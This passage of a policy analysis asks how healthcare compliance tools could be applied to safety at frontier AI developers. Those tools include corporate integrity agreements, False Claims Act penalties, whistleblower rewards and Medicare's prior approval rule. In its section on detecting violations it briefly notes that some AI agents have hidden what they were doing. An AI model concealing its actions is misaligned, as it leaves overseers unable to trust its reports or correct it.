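No US agency has the same leverage over AI developers that OIG has over hospitals, because no single government program provides most of the developers' revenue. But existing law offers several ways to gain similar leverage.

| Route | What could trigger it | What the company would fear | Who would supervise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to avoid a ban on federal contracts | Evidence that the company is not a responsible contractor | Losing government customers | The contracting agency | Most of the company's revenue may come from elsewhere |
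| Deferred prosecution | A federal crime | Criminal charges | The Justice Department, often with a monitor | Careless testing may not be a crime |
| Federal Trade Commission order | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Large penalties for violating the order | The commission, with an outside assessor | The commission isn't an AI safety agency |
| State court settlement | A violation of an AI safety law, or of older laws on deception and nuisance | Contempt of court and further penalties | The court and the attorney general, with a monitor | States have few AI experts |
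| Binding commitments under the EU AI Act | A serious risk across the EU from a general-purpose model | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal of the model | The European AI Office | The Act may not reach prototypes used only inside a company |

The EU process is the closest in form to a corporate integrity agreement. When the European Commission is considering action against a model, the developer can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The Commission can also restrict the model or take it off the European market, which is a more believable threat than closing the company.

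The Federal Trade Commission has extensive experience with long orders, but it has had a failure much like Pfizer's. In 2012 it put Facebook under a 20-year privacy order that required outside assessments every two years. The assessor reported that the company's privacy controls were working, but in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

In the United States, a state court settlement looks like the most practical way to impose a compliance program on a frontier AI developer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already asks for an injunction, and the two sides could agree on settlement terms that a judge then makes a court order. A settlement wouldn't require a new law or proof of a federal crime, and a court could enforce it even after the attorney general who negotiated it had left office. However, OpenAI has not been found liable and might prefer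 to fight the case.

Staff continuity matters when the government oversees a company for five years. Bass, Berry & Sims report that President Trump's administration dismissed the health department's inspector general in January 2025, and that OIG's chief counsel and other experienced officials left over the following months. The Senate didn't confirm a new inspector general until December. OIG still signed agreements that year, but a small AI office could lose much of its expertise if three or four people resigned.

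California would also need technical help. It could choose a monitor, perhaps an accounting firm working with an AI evaluation group, and have the company pay for it, as OIG does with nursing homes. New York may eventually be able to supervise such a settlement too, because its RAISE Act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience putting monitors in banks.

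OIG's timetable would be too slow for a frontier AI developer. Modern Nuclear had 90 days to hire its reviewer, while a frontier developer releases a major model about every 110 days. If a developer signed an agreement with the same deadline the day after a release, its next model could be ready less than three weeks after the monitor arrived. An annual report would come after three or four releases. The agreement should instead forbid new releases until the monitor has started work, and require a report before each release.

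The dollar amounts would also need to increase, since a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $2,500 in about four seconds. But OIG's rule on sales would suit AI well. If Modern Nuclear sells part of its healthcare business, the agreement normally binds the buyer, and an AI agreement could likewise bind whoever acquires a model's weights.

The government should also keep some power to check on the company after the agreement expires. Purdue's agreement ended in 2012. The next year, it began a campaign, designed by the consultancy McKinsey, that sent sales representatives more often to the doctors who prescribed the most OxyContin. OIG's right to inspect a company under such an agreement ends within months of the company's last annual report. An agreement with an AI developer could let the monitor make one unannounced visit a year for another three years, with full access to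 the logs.

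## The penalties and rewards that make companies comply

Much of the pressure on healthcare companies to comply comes from the False Claims Act and the rewards it offers whistleblowers. AI developers face much smaller fines, and no program pays their staff for reporting a skipped safety test. Economists have measured how much these penalties and rewards matter in healthcare.

### What $10 million in false claims can cost

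Suppose a chain of clinics sends Medicare 1,000 false bills of $10,000 each, and an employee files a qui tam suit. The company owes triple damages plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each bill, according to Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation*. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that these 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the inflation figure needed to update them.

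| | Amount |
|---|---|
| False claims | $10 million |
| Triple damages | $30 million |
| Minimum penalties on 1,000 bills | $14.3 million |
| Total | $44.3 million |
| Employee's share if the government joins the suit (15–25%) | $6.6–11.1 million |
| Employee's share if it doesn't (25–30%) | $11.1–13.3 million |

Most successful cases settle, often for much less than $44.3 million. Even the full amount deters fraud only if the company thinks the chance of having to pay it is high enough. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected penalty for a $10 million fraud is $4.4 million. The chance would have to reach about 23 percent before the fraud stopped being profitable on average.

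Leder-Luis and Malani argue in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (2025) that fraud persists partly because expected penalties are too low. They report more than $100 billion in improper federal health insurance payments in 2023, while the government recovers a little over $5 billion a year. Many improper payments are honest mistakes or lack paperwork, so the ratio of the two figures isn't the chance of getting caught, though that chance is probably small.

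The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a total of more than $6.8 billion, the largest in any year of the Act's history, with more than $5.7 billion of it from healthcare. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits, up from 980 the year before. But the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, such as $1.6 billion against the drugmaker Janssen, on which the government has not yet collected anything.

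### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

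Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to qui tam rewards, which are more often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. The gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries. The comparison can't rule out every other explanation, though. For example, nurses and billing clerks may see more of the evidence than employees elsewhere do.

One study found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Its data ended only two years later, so this is weak evidence, but it is discouraging for AI because the new state laws also protect employees without offering a reward.

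Protection often isn't enough because whistleblowers have so much to lose. Among the employees in the study who gave their names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The successful qui tam whistleblowers collected an average of $46.7 million, but they had exposed frauds at some of the country's largest companies.

A typical whistleblower does far worse. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examined 3,269 healthcare suits and found that only 35.7 percent recovered any money. The median award was $250,000, and the median case took 2.6 years. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* estimates that a whistleblower under the Act can expect about $140,000, and finds that rank-and-file employees bear most of the financial costs. An AI engineer who could lose $3 million in unvested shares would need a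 reason other than money to report.

### When lawsuits change conduct

Leder-Luis also tested whether whistleblower suits deter fraud by companies that nobody has sued. For four groups of large, successful Medicare cases, he compared spending on the disputed type of care with spending on other care that had been growing similarly. He estimates that Medicare saved $18.9 billion in the first five years after the suits began, while the settlements brought in $1.9 billion.

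Those cases were among the biggest, so an average suit probably saves much less. But the estimate leaves out any company that the lawsuits scared into stopping a different kind of fraud.

Medicare's rules barred payment for certain implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, within 40 days of a heart attack or 90 days of a procedure to open an artery. Clinical trials had found that these patients didn't benefit. Hospitals implanted the devices anyway, and Medicare paid. Leatrice Ford Richards, a cardiac nurse and consultant, noticed this in patients' records and told administrators at the hospitals she was advising, but they did nothing. She and another consultant then found thousands of such cases in Medicare's claims data and sued in 2008.

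Nearly 500 hospitals eventually paid $280 million, of which the two whistleblowers received $41.8 million. Howard and McCarthy (2020), in *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care*, used Florida records to estimate that the Justice Department's investigation reduced unnecessary implants by 22 percent. They estimated national savings of $2.7 billion over ten years. Because every hospital knew of the investigation, Howard and McCarthy had no unaffected hospitals for comparison, so they compared implants that fell outside Medicare's rule with those that met it. They also accounted for some doctors responding by waiting until just after the 90 days had passed.

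Lawsuits did much less to reduce unnecessary ambulance rides. Medicare pays for an ambulance to take a kidney patient to dialysis only if no other transport is safe, but companies were driving patients who could have taken a car or bus. Prosecutors brought 43 criminal cases, and the government and whistleblowers filed 26 civil ones. Then, in December 2014, Medicare began requiring ambulance companies in three states to prove a patient's medical need before it would pay for repeated rides. It later extended the rule to nearby states.

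*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) uses the different starting dates of the approval rule, criminal cases and civil suits to separate their effects. Rides fell by 68 percent after the approval rule took effect. Two years after a district's first criminal case, the effect on spending was only 20 to 25 percent as large as the rule's, and civil suits had no measurable effect. Patients didn't miss more dialysis or die more often under the approval rule.

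*Ambulance Taxis*, the same economists' summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains why the lawsuits failed. Prosecutors pursued only a few dozen of more than a thousand suspect companies. Those that lost often paid less than half of what they owed, and a small company could simply dissolve. Under the approval rule, a company that couldn't show medical need wasn't paid in the first place.

Hospitals are easier to deter because they have buildings, reputations and money to lose. A leading AI developer resembles a hospital in this respect, so large penalties could influence it. But a developer could also cause a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, and then, like the small ambulance company, it would be unable to pay.

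### What an AI developer stands to lose

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if the three violations that the Midas Project alleged against it were proved. METR notes that Illinois will charge $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement; Anthropic took in $1,000 about every half second that quarter.

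| | Healthcare company | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial penalty | Triple damages plus at least $14,308 per false claim | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the EU |
| Who can seek it | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | California's attorney general; the European Commission |
| Reward for exposing a violation | 15 to 30 percent of the recovery | None for AI safety violations as such |
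| Loss of business | Exclusion from federal health programs | Removal of a model from the EU market |
| Approval in advance | Required by Medicare for some services | No general requirement in the United States |

The EU's fine is the only one in the table that could seriously hurt a leading developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so a 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. But the EU would use the previous financial year's revenue, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

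Private lawsuits could also be expensive. OpenAI faces the class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. But someone generally has to suffer harm before they can sue for damages, so a developer that skips a test has little to fear from private plaintiffs if no one is harmed. A clinic, by contrast, owes a penalty for a false bill even if Medicare catches the bill and doesn't pay it. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't penalize developers for skipping tests either.

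Even California's fine may not survive, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then to override state AI laws and argues that no president or agency can erase them.

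Congress has more power to override state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By the end of September, Duball reported, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. The state laws therefore stand for now, but a developer deciding how much to spend on compliance may reasonably wonder how long they will last.

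### Paying AI whistleblowers

Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the effort to strengthen the False Claims Act in 1986, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would forbid retaliation against people who report AI dangers or violations and let them recover double back pay. It would not reward them for reporting, and the same impasse has stalled it.

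Some AI employees could already earn a reward under other laws. The Department of Justice uses the False Claims Act against federal contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements. If a developer won a government contract by lying about how well it protected a model, an engineer who knew about the lie could sue. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in larger cases, and it might pay someone who reported that a developer had misled investors about safety. Neither route would reward someone who reported that a developer had skipped a bioweapons test it had promised only to the public.

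A reward based on California's fines would be too small to fill this gap. A quarter of the $1 million maximum fine is $250,000, and many AI engineers would lose several times that in shares if they had to leave. The state would need to raise the fines or set a minimum reward, perhaps $2 million for exposing a serious violation.

A whistleblower program for AI developers would also need to reward reports of violations that had not yet caused harm. Leder-Luis points out that False Claims Act rewards depend on what a fraud has already cost, though much of a whistleblower's value lies in preventing future fraud. At an AI developer, almost all of that value would lie in preventing future harm. An employee whose report stops a dangerous release has prevented a great deal of harm, but there may be no damages to pay her a share of.

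Business groups argue that rewards undermine compliance programs by giving an employee who sees a problem growing a reason to keep quiet inside the company and take it to a lawyer. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the reward at 10 percent for anyone who sued without first using the company's own reporting system. It would also ban qui tam suits over conduct that a company had already disclosed to the government.

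The evidence doesn't strongly support the reasonable concern that rewards make employees bypass internal channels or bring baseless claims. A Harvard study found no support for it, according to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, though the law firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in that conclusion. A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. And in the defibrillator case, Richards told the hospitals first.

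A cap could be dangerous at an AI developer if it forced employees to wait for an internal answer while a release went ahead. A better rule would pay a bonus to employees who reported internally first, but let them go to the authorities as soon as a release was near.

Reports should probably go to a government agency, as they do at the SEC, rather than begin as lawsuits. The evidence may include instructions for a weapon, and few judges could assess it. Using an agency would also avoid the risk that courts find such lawsuits unconstitutional. A federal judge in Florida held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, and an appeals court vacated that ruling only on 1 September 2026, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026). The appeals court left other constitutional challenges undecided, and the losing side will probably ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according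 to Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*.

### The case for light rules

Many people in government and the industry think heavy penalties would be a mistake while AI is changing so quickly. The developers understand their models far better than any regulator does. Trump made this argument when he announced the accord, saying models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" and not the last thing the companies would do.

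Rules can also go out of date before anyone enforces them. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals in a report by the House's AI task force were already obsolete because of technological progress. If Congress had written those proposals into law, companies would now have to spend money on the wrong precautions. Voluntary standards are easier to revise, and companies can try different approaches and copy the ones that work.

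Strict rules may also suit large companies better than small ones. After Medicare began requiring advance approval, the number of companies driving dialysis patients fell by about a quarter. Some that left had depended on fraud, but others may have provided too few rides to justify the paperwork. If every admitted mistake leads to a large fine, developers will also share fewer of the near misses that their competitors could learn from.

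Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the opposite view. Duball quotes him as saying that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and changes to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences when developers make unsafe decisions.

The case for light rules is strong against detailed technical requirements, such as a law that names particular tests, but much weaker against large penalties for companies that break their own promises. Developers can revise their frameworks, so a bigger fine wouldn't tie them to an obsolete test. But the law would also have to set out what a framework must specify, or developers would make their promises vaguer.

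### Whether the seven elements could work for AI safety

The argument that the seven elements could govern safety at an AI developer depends on four premises:

1. The safety rules can be clear enough for someone to check.
2. Someone will detect violations.
3. Someone inside the company can stop a release.
4. Breaking the rules costs the company more than keeping them.

The first premise holds for a developer's procedures. A developer can state which tests it will run, who must approve a release and who may use an unreleased model as clearly as Medicare stated its rule on defibrillators. The premise holds only partly for capability thresholds, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to release, and experts will go on disputing it. Medicare could base its rule on clinical trials, and there are no trials of AI catastrophes. But Medicare's rule also left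 room for judgment. When one hospital reviewed its implants that seemed to violate the rule, it found no justification for 15 percent. The others were potentially justifiable or had the wrong diagnosis on file, and the Justice Department's team was largely willing to accept exceptions. Enforcement still reduced unnecessary implants.

Detection is harder. Richards and her partner could search Medicare's claims for suspicious implants, but no outsider can search a developer's test records, and some AI agents have hidden what they were doing. Medicare has its data because it won't pay without a claim. A regulator could similarly require a standard record of every safety test and release decision, and let auditors compare a sample with the original logs. California has taken a small step. METR reports that large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments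 of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Summaries that companies write themselves won't expose much, so for now detection depends mainly on employees, who have little financial reason to come forward.

The third premise is doubtful if only the chief executive can stop a release and wants it to go ahead. Giving a compliance officer the power to delay a launch until the board committee meets would help. Healthcare has a precedent for checking before an irreversible step. The hospital that reviewed its implants agreed in its settlement that doctors would complete a checklist before implanting a defibrillator.

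Competition makes stopping harder for an AI developer. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the board may conclude that the company would lose customers by delaying without making anyone safer, and it may be right. Medicare's ambulance rule dealt with this problem by applying to every company in a state at once, so an honest company didn't lose patients to one that skipped the paperwork. Common rules could similarly protect developers that sell in the same market. They would be less effective against a foreign company that released its model's weights for anyone to download.

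The fourth premise is false in the United States today, at least for fines. Legislators could raise the fines, but no later penalty can undo a catastrophe or make a bankrupt company pay for it. Suppose that skipping a test saves a developer $500 million and creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million. The company therefore expects to profit from a decision that is bad for the world, even if the courts would hold it fully liable.

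A fine for skipping the test could change the developer's decision, because the developer would owe it whether or not the catastrophe happened. In this example, the fine would have to exceed $300 million if the regulator caught every skipped test, and $600 million if it caught half of them. The EU's maximum fine would be large enough for a company of Anthropic's size, but California's is hundreds of times too small.

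The other remedy is to require approval before a release, an approach that worked very well for ambulance rides. Medicare's reviewers had an easier job than an AI regulator would, since they only had to decide whether a patient could travel safely by car. They still approved just 35 percent of requests in the first year and about 60 percent later, according to Eliason and colleagues. A regulator with few AI experts could delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones because the paperwork looked complete. It would make sense to start with the few models that reach the highest risk levels in their developer's own framework, and to ask first for proof that the developer ran its tests and put the promised safeguards in place.
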